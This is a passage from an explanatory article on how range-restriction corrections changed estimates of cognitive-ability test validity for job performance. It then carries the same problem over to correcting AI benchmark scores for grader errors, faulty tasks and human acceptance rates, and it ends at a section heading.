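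Other analysts have found less restriction without applying the 10 percent reduction. In 2014 Christopher Berry, who later co-wrote the revision, and two colleagues estimated ratios of .89 for White workers, .86 for Black workers and .85 for Hispanic workers in the battery's data, with a weighted average of .88. Salgado and Moscoso said their own figure differed because Berry's team had not counted variation between occupations. Leaving out that variation makes sense if people apply mainly for jobs that suit their abilities, but it understates restriction if they apply more widely.

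Jeffrey Cucina and Theodore Hayes checked Hunter's large correction against other training research, much of it military. The correction raises the battery's validity for training success to .56, in line with that research, which suggests that the battery's studies did have substantial restriction. Sackett and colleagues replied that the armed forces had selected their trainees partly on an ability test, while employers in the battery's studies had not. They also found a ratio of 1.01 in the newer training studies, which means no restriction. If they are right, the match at .56 is a coincidence.

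### Why does the indirect formula give higher values?

The direct formula assumes that performance rises as steeply with test scores among workers as among applicants. Indirect restriction breaks this assumption. Hiring narrows the range of real ability but not the luck in the scores, so luck accounts for more of the difference between workers' scores, and the slope becomes flatter. The direct formula applies this flatter slope to applicants and so corrects too little.

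Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) preferred Case IV for this reason. It estimates how much hiring narrowed the range of real ability, corrects the correlation for that, and then allows again for the error in the test. By their estimate, earlier meta-analyses had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent. Le and Schmidt (2006) noted that researchers had often wrongly believed the direct formula was good enough. In 2008 Schmidt and two colleagues published a Case IV estimate of .62 for jobs of medium complexity, compared with the figure of about .50 that Hunter had reported.

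That increase depends heavily on the test's reliability. Hunter's ratio of .67 gives a validity of .62 if the reliability among applicants is .81, but only .53 if it is .94, the value that Salgado and Moscoso calculated for Hunter's combination of abilities. With the same ratio, a reliability of .81 among applicants implies only .58 among workers. A reliability of .94 implies .87, which leaves less for Case IV to correct.

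Case IV also makes Hunter's ratio harder to believe, because it implies that the spread of real ability narrowed even more than the spread of scores. An analyst who accepts the ratio should correct more than Hunter did, but must also believe that employers who never saw the battery's scores hired on something nearly identical to it. At the more plausible ratio of .86, Case IV adds only .01 to .03 to the result of the direct correction.

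The Case IV formula assumes that the employer's hiring criteria are related to performance only through the ability that the test measures. An interviewer who also favors reliable or sociable people violates that assumption if those qualities improve performance. *Revisiting Case IV*, published in 2013, examined how far such violations could bias the result and recommended ways to avoid such stringent assumptions. Sackett and colleagues had used Case IV to show that plausible indirect restriction would raise their estimate only from .31 to .34. Oh, Le and Roth argued that this substantially understated the effect, a bias they think favored the revision.

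Salgado and Moscoso used Case IV on their own data and still got lower estimates than Hunter: .50 for highly complex jobs, .44 for medium ones and .32 for simple ones. Part of the difference comes from the correction for rater unreliability. In 39 of the battery's studies, they found an average agreement between raters of .70, where Hunter had assumed .60. With that reliability, Hunter's observed validity of .28 becomes .33 instead of .36 before any correction for range restriction. Salgado and Moscoso consider ability tests excellent predictors, so hostility to the tests is unlikely to explain their finding that Hunter had overestimated.

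### Can a ranking mix corrected and uncorrected values?

The revision also ranks selection methods, but Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The need for “Considered Estimation” versus “Conservative Estimation”* that Sackett and colleagues had corrected only some of the methods for range restriction. One method may therefore have a higher validity than another because it predicts better, because its studies had less range restriction, or because it was corrected and the other was not. In the critics' simulations, this unequal treatment led to wrong decisions. Their co-authors included Oh, Le and Salgado.

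For example, integrity tests and cognitive ability tests tie at .31, but only the figure for integrity tests is corrected for range restriction. The correction was applied in both meta-analyses behind that figure, which would be about .25 without it. Leaving the correction out for both kinds of test would break the tie in favor of ability tests, and correcting both would probably do the same.

How much the ranking could change depends on how restricted the range was in the ability studies. If the other estimates stay the same, the direct formula brings ability tests level with work samples at a U of 1.07, with biodata at 1.26, with job knowledge tests at 1.34 and with structured interviews at 1.42. The adjusted ratio from the older battery studies, 1.16, would therefore move ability tests past work samples but not past the other three. Structured interviews would lose first place only if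 U were close to Hunter's value, and they would keep it even then if their own studies needed a comparable correction.

Bobko and colleagues also objected that the ranking compares unlike things. Cognitive ability is a psychological trait, while an interview is a way of collecting information. One interviewer may mainly test reasoning and another may ask about teamwork, so the average validity of interviews depends partly on which traits the interviewers assessed. Some interviews measure cognitive ability, so ranking interviews above ability tests does not show that ability matters less.

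The critics' alternative, which they call considered estimation, would treat range restriction the same way for every method. Researchers would also separate the results for interviews and similar methods by the trait assessed, re-examine earlier meta-analyses, and allow for studies that appear in more than one of them. They would report how the results change under other reasonable assumptions and apply the same care to average score differences between groups. U could still differ between methods. Oh and colleagues had themselves stressed that the spread of workers' scores is usually much closer to that of applicants' scores for personality tests than for ability tests. The approach therefore needs a believable value for each method, and those values are often missing.

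Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, objected that they had used "conservative estimation" in a narrow, specific sense, while Bobko and colleagues had applied the term to all of the revision's methodological choices. They said most of the criticisms had nothing to do with that principle. This is a fair answer to the complaint about traits and methods, which would apply under any approach to range restriction. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about unequal treatment, which follows directly from correcting only where the data allow it.

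The researchers who revised the estimates had already agreed with another commentator in 2023 that choosing selection methods should not be a horse race. They recommended using meta-analyses to identify promising methods rather than to supply an exact validity for a particular employer. For that purpose, a difference of .02 between work samples and ability tests hardly matters, though it matters more to an employer who takes the ranking literally.

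### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The most useful data would be scores on the same test for everyone who applied for a job and for those still in it when researchers collect performance ratings. Comparing the two groups' standard deviations would show how much hiring and later departures had narrowed the range of scores, without assuming anything about the employer's methods. To represent the literature, researchers would need such data from many occupations and for each type of selection method. Oh and colleagues have called for large public collections of applicant data, which would also show how far national norms differ from the applicant pools for particular jobs.

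Researchers can no longer test the applicants in older concurrent studies, but they could still find out how the employers hired. Technical reports or company records may show whether the workers had taken the same test, a close variant or something unrelated. Counting these cases would test Sackett's claim that strong overlap is rare. Researchers would also need to know the order of the hiring steps, because many firms reject applicants at one stage before measuring them at the next. The usual formulas assume that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, and Oh and colleagues warn that these formulas do not directly apply to hiring in stages.

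The population that the estimate should describe depends on how the estimate will be used, and better data would not change that. An employer needs the validity among applicants. A government agency that advises people on which occupations to enter may care about the whole workforce, which Hunter's wider pool matches more closely. The same test can have a validity near .4 for the employer and near .5 for the agency.

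## How much do newer data and the choice of outcome change the estimate?

Much of the argument over range restriction concerns old studies. Four fifths of the 515 studies Hunter analyzed date from the 1950s and 1960s, according to the 2015 review *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* The 2022 revision reused the same studies. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) combined only studies from this century. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the average observed validity of cognitive ability tests was .16. Correcting for measurement error in the criterion, and for range restriction only in the predictive studies, raised the average to .22.

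If validity is .22, someone who scores above the median on the test has a 57 percent chance of performing above the median, compared with 60 percent if it is .31. Validity still varies between settings, with a standard deviation of .11 after correction, so it should exceed about .08 in nine settings out of ten. An earlier version of the analysis, with 113 studies, gave .23, which Sackett and colleagues noted would drop ability tests from fifth to twelfth in their ranking.

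A low estimate can have three explanations. The analysts may have made smaller corrections than their predecessors did, so that only the arithmetic has changed. The applicants and jobs may have changed, so that the test really does predict less for today's employers. Or supervisors' ratings, used as the outcome, may miss much of what ability contributes to a job.

### Studies from this century

Smaller corrections explain most of the fall from .51 to .31, but little of the further fall to .22. Observed validity averages about .24 in the studies behind the .31 estimate and .16 in the recent ones, so the gap exists before any correction. Even Hunter's U of 1.5 would raise the recent estimate only to about .30, assuming a rating reliability of .60. So even if the critics are entirely right about concurrent studies, recent data would not bring the estimate back to .51.

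The decline had started by the 1970s. When the National Academies committee compared the two sets of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, it found lower validities in those conducted after 1972 and called the drop "puzzling and obviously somewhat worrisome". According to the 2015 review, the later studies were larger, averaging 146 people compared with 75. Small samples therefore don't explain the drop well, and neither does a change of test, since both sets used the same battery.

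Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, raised a different concern about the recent studies after seeing the earlier version of the analysis. Researchers often include an ability test only as a baseline, to show that a new measure improves on it. An improvement is easier to show when the ability test predicts poorly, so studies with low validities for ability may be more likely to be published.

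Sackett and colleagues had heard the same concern at a conference and checked for the bias. They added more studies, including some they had requested from practitioners, and sorted the collection into three groups: studies in which a new measure improved on the ability test, studies in which it did not, and studies that did not test for improvement. The validity of ability tests did not differ between the groups. It also did not differ significantly between studies from consultants and those in the searchable literature.

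They called these checks preliminary but also concluded that the bias was absent, which a lack of significant differences cannot establish. Still, if the bias were large enough to explain the fall from .31 to .22, validities should have been higher in studies whose researchers had no new measure to promote.

### Applicants have become more alike

*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) looked for the cause among the applicants. It compared their scores at four points in time on the Wonderlic, a short ability test that employers have used for decades. Within occupations, the scores became steadily less spread out. In 21 occupations with data from all four periods, the average standard deviation fell from 7.5 points in 1973 to 6.4 in 1992, 6.3 in 2003 and 5.8 in 2014. Among cashiers it fell from 7.4 to 5.7, and among truck drivers from 7.7 to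 5.7.

Steel and Fariborzi attribute the narrowing to rising education. Some jobs now require more knowledge, and some employers ask for a degree as a rough substitute for an ability test. Either way, many people who would score low on the test never apply, so it has fewer people to screen out.

This is why national norms now overstate range restriction. The national standard deviation on the Wonderlic is about 7.6 points. In an invented example, hiring narrows the spread of applicants' scores by 5 percent, and validity among the workers hired is .21 after correction for rating error. The table shows how the validity estimate changes if an analyst uses the national standard deviation instead of the applicants' own.

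| Year | Applicants' SD | Workers' SD | U from applicants | U from national norms | Validity corrected with applicants' SD | Validity corrected with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 1.05 | 1.06 | .22 | .22 |
| 2014 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 1.05 | 1.37 | .22 | .28 |

In 1973 the norms did no harm, because applicants for a typical job varied almost as much as the national population. By 2014 the same norms and formula would have added .06 to the validity estimate, a gain no employer could obtain by testing its applicants. An analyst cannot tell from the formula that the norms are out of date.

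The example is also relevant to Hunter's pool of workers from all jobs, which served much the same purpose as a national norm. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the use of that pool when the studies were done. State employment offices used the battery to refer unemployed people to employers, and those people probably resembled the workforce at large. Most of the jobs studied were entry-level, and only 4 percent of the studies covered jobs that required a degree. Even if that defense holds for the 1950s and 1960s, it does little to justify using the same correction today.

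Steel and Fariborzi then examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods. The correlations dropped sharply over time, both with and without corrections, and range restriction corrections are now minimal in about three quarters of cases. In the largest difference they found, which should not be read as the typical decline, ability scores explained 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in the older corrected data and 2.6 percent in the contemporary data. Taking square roots gives validities of about .65 and .16, so the sixteenfold difference in variance explained is a fourfold difference in validity.

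The comparison is weakened by a change of tests partway through. Only about 50 of the 649 coefficients come from Wonderlic studies, all from 1992 or later, and the rest come from the battery. When Steel and Fariborzi pooled Wonderlic applicants from all occupations, they also found that the standard deviation had fallen from about 8.1 to 6.0. They had not expected this, because the national spread of ability scores is very stable. If people had only sorted themselves more finely between occupations, the spread within each occupation would have narrowed but the overall spread would have stayed the same. Something must have kept low or high scorers out of the whole pool. Education could have done that, but so could a change in which employers used the Wonderlic.

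By a rough calculation, narrower applicant pools might explain most of the drop in the battery's validity from .32 to .22. The .32 comes from the early studies, after correction for rating error. If the standard deviation of scores shrinks from 7.5 to 5.8, and a point on the test still goes with the same difference in performance, validity falls to .25. That would account for about .07 of the .10 drop, leaving about .03 for changes in the jobs themselves.

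Sackett's team had offered an explanation of that kind. Manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, and supervisors could judge those workers mainly by the quantity and quality of what they produced. More people now work in teams, so ratings may give more weight to cooperation and helping colleagues, which ability predicts less well. Cucina and Hayes find the drop in validity paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability tests have usually predicted performance better in complex jobs. But if complex jobs also require degrees and teamwork, ability may matter more to the work even as test scores do less to separate the applicants who have the degree.

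### Other outcomes give higher validities

All the estimates so far rely mainly on supervisors' ratings. When researchers measure performance in other ways, ability tests often predict it much better. The clearest comparison in Cucina and Hayes uses data that Hunter collected separately from the battery. Ability had a validity of .49 for hands-on performance tests (11 studies, 3,281 people) and .27 for supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people), corrected for error in the outcome but not for range restriction.

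An earlier meta-analysis by Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern for several kinds of reasoning test. Each cell in the table shows the observed validity, followed in parentheses by the validity corrected for error in the outcome and for range restriction.

| Reasoning test | Training performance | Work simulations | Supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | .18 (.25) | .32 (.43) | .11 (.17) |
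| Quantitative | .42 (.55) | .47 (.62) | .20 (.31) |
| Verbal | .41 (.54) | .38 (.51) | .14 (.23) |
| Logic-based | .46 (.60) | .46 (.60) | .17 (.27) |

Even before correction, quantitative reasoning predicted performance in work simulations better than it predicted supervisor ratings, with observed validities of .47 and .20. The analysts assumed a reliability of .80 for simulations and .60 for ratings, so ratings received the larger correction for measurement error, but the corrected validity for ratings was still much lower. This kind of correction cannot restore parts of the job that all supervisors overlook or remove a bias they share.

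The most extreme figures come from Project A, the U.S. Army's large study of soldiers' performance in the 1980s. Ability had a validity of .65 for general soldiering proficiency and .63 for core technical proficiency, but only .15 for a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. All three figures are corrected for range restriction. Without that correction, the first two would be .47 and .43. The correction is easier to defend here than in the battery's studies because the Army had selected its recruits partly on an ability test. The .15 is not corrected for error in the ratings, but correcting it with a reliability of .60 would raise it only to .19.

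The contrast between .65 and .15 nevertheless exaggerates the difference in validity between job proficiency and supervisors' judgments. The .15 is for a method factor, which captures what the ratings have in common because they are ratings and is narrower than a supervisor's overall judgment. The proficiency measures combined hands-on tests, ratings, and written tests of job and training knowledge. People who do well on one written test tend to do well on another, so some of the .65 may reflect skill at taking tests. Hunter's figures of .49 and .27 are a better guide to the size of the gap.

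The psychologists also disagree about what a hands-on test measures. A soldier who repairs a radio while an observer ticks off the steps will probably try hard for those few minutes. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, in which effort matters as well as skill. Sackett and colleagues therefore expect ability to predict what people can do at their best (maximum performance) more strongly than what they usually do (typical performance).

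Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction explains the results, because participants who know a study is only for research may not try their hardest. They also point out that personality predicted the two Project A proficiency measures at .25 and .26, higher than the .18 for the ratings factor. If those measures captured only what soldiers could do at full effort, personality should have predicted them less well.

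Work simulations and supervisors' ratings can't substitute for each other as outcomes. In the data that Hayes and colleagues assembled, the two correlated at only .20, or .35 after corrections. AI evaluators face a similar choice of outcome when code passes a benchmark's automatic tests but a project's maintainers would reject it.

Sackett and colleagues replied that their estimate concerns only supervisors' ratings of overall performance. They accept that ability probably predicts technical performance and learning better than it predicts these ratings, and that ratings may leave out important parts of a job. They also note that the 1998 summary relied mostly on ratings.

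Cucina and Hayes conclude that validities for objective measures are still near .51, but the published .51 was an estimate for supervisors' ratings. A high validity for hands-on tests is a good reason to value ability tests, but it has no bearing on whether Hunter corrected the ratings data properly. Salgado and Moscoso also found that validity depended on the outcome in their reanalysis of the battery, which covered ratings, production records, work samples, instructors' ratings and grades.

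### Keeping or dropping the ability test

Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, examined what an employer would lose by dropping ability tests. They used the revised validities for six methods: ability tests, biodata, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests, which ask applicants how they would handle a problem at work. Leaving out the ability test generally had little or no effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact (a much lower hiring rate for one group than for another). Employers would still have to give up some validity to bring the ratio of hiring rates up to .80, the usual standard in the United States.

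Among combinations with the same number of methods, Sackett and colleagues found virtually the same average validity with and without ability tests. Removing the ability test from the full set of six cuts validity from .61 to .56, as noted earlier, but that comparison doesn't replace the test with another method, as an employer could. In the full set, the best weight for the ability test had fallen from .40, the largest, to .23, the fourth largest.

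Many of the revision's critics want to keep using cognitive ability tests. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), Kulikowski called it premature to revisit their role, in part because the revised estimate does not take job complexity into account. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), which he wrote with Cucina, Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, defends the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. Cucina and Hayes had already warned that an employer who replaces an ability test with a job knowledge test is still testing ability without realizing it, because the two tests overlap.

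Sackett's team does not want to abolish ability tests either. Job knowledge tests and work samples are of no use with untrained applicants, structured interviews are hard to run for thousands of people, and empirically keyed biodata needs a large study first. An ability test is ready to use at once. Berry and colleagues' calculation also uses overall job performance as the outcome, so it does not show that an employer who cares most about technical skill or learning could drop the test with as little loss.

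The case for ability testing looks strongest where training is long and expensive. Cucina and Hayes cited a validity of .55 across ten Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees. Sackett and colleagues called ability the best available predictor for such jobs, but added that nobody had yet re-examined the training estimates for the range restriction problem they had found in the job performance estimates.

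## When does correcting for faulty graders or tasks inflate an AI score?

The dispute over range restriction arose because psychologists measured a correction in some studies and applied it to others. AI evaluators run the same risk when they adjust a benchmark score. They may estimate a grader's mistakes from an older model's outputs, look for faulty tasks only among those the model failed, or divide an AI's score by a human score. These adjustments address real errors, but if the cases used to estimate an adjustment differ from the rest of the evaluation, the adjusted score can be less accurate than the raw one.

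### Correcting for a model grader's mistakes

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. The outputs it accepts are therefore a mixture of correct ones and incorrect ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

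Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .80 accepts 50 percent of a model's outputs. The true rate is then .30/.70, or 43 percent. With these error rates, the correction lowers observed scores below 67 percent and raises those above it, because a more successful model produces fewer bad outputs for the grader to wrongly accept and more good ones for it to wrongly reject.

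The denominator measures how well the grader separates good outputs from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by .70 makes any error in the numerator 43 percent larger, and a worse grader increases the error more.

If the specificity of .80 came from an older model's outputs, and the grader rejects only 65 percent of the new model's bad outputs, the true rate is .15/.55, or 27 percent. The corrected score of 43 percent is then 16 points too high, even though it is lower than the observed 50 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other observed scores.

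| Observed score | Corrected with the old specificity (.80) | True rate if specificity is .65 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 27% | 16 points |
| 65% | 64% | 55% | 10 points |
| 76% | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 80% | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

At an observed score of 76 percent, the outdated correction moves the score in the wrong direction. The overstatement is smaller for more successful models because the grader has fewer bad outputs to misjudge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives a general formula for the error. When only specificity has changed, the error equals the true failure rate times the drop in specificity, divided by the old denominator. In the example, that is .73 × .15/.70, or .16.

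### Do a grader's error rates carry over to a new model?

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set (the outputs that people checked) as on the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible when evaluators use the same grader and prompt throughout, but they acknowledge that an answer's length and style may also affect the grader.

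They tried the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of six models. But they drew the calibration set at random from the same collection of comparisons, so its error rates were likely to match those in the rest of the data. An evaluator who borrows error rates from a different model can't count on such a match.

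*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested what happens when a grader used on one AI agent is then used on another. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch, or proposed code change, and automatic tests that the agent cannot see check whether it works. Three model graders judged patches from 35 agents on 250 of the problems by reading them, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results.

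The graders' error rates varied widely from agent to agent. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrongly accepted 2 percent of one agent's failed patches and 69 percent of another's, and the other two graders varied even more. On the same problems, the graders accepted failed patches from the more successful half of agents 21 to 26 points more often than from the less successful half. That gap is larger than the invented 15-point drop in specificity, from .80 to .65. A plausible explanation is that a strong agent's failed patch looks more like a real fix, but the study is observational and cannot establish the cause.

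Li then corrected each new version's score with the grader's error rates on the previous version. The correction raised the average error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5, and it made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Noise in the estimated error rates explains only part of this. In two sets of simulations where the grader treated all agents alike, the correction multiplied the error by an average of 1.5 and 1.7, but in the real data it multiplied the error by 5.2, more than in any single simulation. Even before correction, the scores overstated the newer versions' improvement by an average of 2.8 points.

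These results have limits. Li treated the automatic tests as correct, but they have faults of their own. All 35 agents ran on the same simple framework, although eight agents on another framework showed the same link between success and wrongly accepted patches. A fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, judged only part of the sample because of an outage, and borrowed error rates led to much smaller errors for this grader, averaging 5.2 points.

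Correcting a model's score with the grader's error rates on another model can also make it look worse than it is. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was right 77 percent of the time and Qwen 72 percent. The grader, Mistral Large, judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers and accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct responses but only 75 percent of Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the grader's error rates on Qwen, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. The formula still failed with separate error rates for each model, because the grader was so inaccurate on Gemma's responses that the interval for Gemma's score ran from 0 to 100 percent.

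*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way that grading error depends on the model under test. When one model's answers served as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. Some of this would happen even if the grader's error rates were the same for every model, since an imperfect grader tends to overstate low scores and understate high ones. The paper recommends measuring the errors separately for each pair of model and grader.

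A grader may also disagree with the reference standard because it applies different rules. In Li's data on customer-service agents, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks when an automatic check of the final database was used. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o almost 18 points higher than Claude. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The database check ignored the rule, but the grader often cited it when rejecting Claude's work. Estimating the grader's error rates can't settle whether the rule should count.

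### Which outputs should people check?

Evaluators can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by using prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The grader scores every output, people check a sample, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average excess in that sample:

estimate = grader's average on all outputs − average of (grader's score − human score) on the checked outputs

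If people check a large random sample of outputs from the earlier model, which had an observed score of 50 percent and a true rate of 27 percent, they will find that the grader overstates the score by about 23 points, and the corrected estimate will be about 27 percent. The method makes no assumptions about the grader's quality, so a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

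Prediction-powered inference makes the strong assumption that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that chance alone decides which outputs people check. Under that assumption, it proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity formula.

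This method can give the wrong answer when it relies on old human labels, even if the grader's error rates have not changed. Suppose the older model's true rate was 30 percent, and the grader had a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .80. The grader would have accepted 41 percent of the model's outputs, which is 11 points too many. For a new model with a true rate of 43 percent, the excess is only 7 points, so subtracting 11 from the observed 50 percent gives 39 percent, which is too low. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 43 percent, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it loses this advantage if the error rates also differ between models.

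Companies often check the outputs that users complain about or that an automatic filter flags. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of such selection on conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias remained, while the 95 percent intervals narrowed and contained the true value much less often than they should have. Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem, because the grader's errors in the sample differ from its errors elsewhere. In this experiment, the selection made users look less satisfied than they were. A developer who mostly checked successful outputs would get a score that was too high.

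The safest remedy is to check a random sample of the new model's own outputs, which takes labor. A model grader may save little of that labor when the aim is to compare two versions. With 80 tasks checked for both versions, Li's intervals averaged 14.9 points wide using the test results alone and 14.2 points wide after adding the grader's verdicts. Evaluators who still want to reuse old labels should at least show that the grader's error rates are similar for the two models. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and warns that a small measured difference does not make the reuse safe. In a comparison of the same two models on mathematics, the difference in the grader's error rates was not statistically significant, but borrowed error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind when the true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

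### Removing faulty tasks

Automatic tests can also misjudge outputs, often because the task is badly built. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working solutions. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

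The 59.4 percent applies to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. Unfair tests cause failures, so they will be more common among difficult tasks than in a random sample. The 82 faulty tasks are 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may include more faulty ones, but nothing in the audit suggests that they are faulty at the same rate.

Li's data show how much the tests' apparent error rate depends on which patches are checked. A separate model, which could see the project's own solution but not the test results, reviewed a sample of patches. It disagreed with the tests on 49 percent of the passing patches that most graders had rejected, and on 23 percent of the failing patches that most had accepted. Where all the graders agreed with the tests, it disagreed on only 3 percent. The reviewing model can make mistakes too, but quoting only the 49 percent would give a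 very misleading impression of the tests.

In a hypothetical case, a model passes 208 of 400 tasks, or 52 percent. Auditors examine 60 of its 192 failures and find that 30 came from faulty tasks. They then audit a sample of the passes and find that the tests wrongly accepted 20 percent of the sample.

| Treatment | Passes | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 208 | 400 | 52% |
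| Drop the 30 faulty tasks | 208 | 370 | 56% |
| Drop half of all failures | 208 | 304 | 68% |
| Drop half of all failures and 20% of passes | 166 | 262 | 63% |
| Drop half of all failures and count 20% of passes as failures | 166 | 304 | 55% |

Dropping half of all failures is reasonable only if the 60 audited failures resemble the other 132. If the auditors started with the most suspicious tasks, the rest may contain few faults, which would make the corrected score of 68 percent much too high. Meta-analysts made the same mistake when they applied an artifact distribution from one kind of study to another.

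Even 56 percent may be too high, because an audit limited to failures can only raise the score. The 30 faulty tasks are about 16 percent of the failures. If the same share of the passed tasks were faulty, removing those too would bring the score back to 52 percent. Overly strict tests should be more common among failures, so some increase is probably justified, but auditors cannot know how much until they examine the passed tasks.

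Dropping the 20 percent of passes that the tests wrongly accepted gives a score of 63 percent, and counting them as failures gives 55 percent. If the description was clear and the tests were too lenient, the model failed a fair task, and dropping the task leaves out a real failure. If the description was misleading, dropping the task makes more sense. Among the failures on faulty tasks, a working solution that the tests rejected should count as a pass, but an output that would have failed under fair tests should not. Auditors therefore have to examine the model's outputs as well as the tasks.

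In its first audit, OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, retracts that advice and covers both overly strict and overly lenient tests. An automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27 percent of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34 percent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. The engineers identified lenient tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review.

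These percentages have a better basis than the 59.4 percent from the earlier audit because the filter covered every task. But nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as thoroughly as the flagged ones, so their accuracy depends on how many faults the filter missed.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. It may have passed more, so its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 70 to 100 percent. Removing only the broken tasks that it failed would always raise its score, but wouldn't establish where in that range its score on the sound tasks falls.

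A model can pass an unfair task because it has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. That parameter appeared in the model's reasoning and in the project's published release notes. An evaluator who drops faulty tasks should drop passes like these too.

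### Dividing by a human acceptance rate

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, examined the passes on SWE-bench Verified instead of the failures. In a study published in March 2026, it asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (patches submitted for inclusion in a project). Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks from three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

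The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which patches were human. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR took the shortfall as a sign of how inconsistent such decisions are, and divided each model's acceptance rate by .68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would therefore have an adjusted rate of .34/.68, or 50 percent. All of the human patches pass the automatic tests, so METR left the test scores unchanged.

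On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 24 points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the division, the gap was 35 points. Both figures assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches gave some support for this assumption, since maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only 1 of the 27 tasks involved. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4 percent, which came from tasks selected for their difficulty.

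#### How uncertain is the divisor?

The 68 percent divisor comes from a small sample, in which reviewers accepted 32 of 47 patches. If the reviews were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the human acceptance rate would run from about 54 to 80 percent. Dividing 34 percent by those limits gives a range of 43 to 63 percent, even if the 34 percent is exact.

If the AI rate came from 95 tasks, its sampling error alone would put the adjusted score between about 36 and 64 percent. Adding the uncertainty in the human rate widens the range to roughly 33 to 67 percent. METR acknowledged that its published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human rate. Every model's score is divided by the same number, so an error in that number would move all the adjusted scores up or down together without changing their order.

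#### What must be true of the maintainers' errors?

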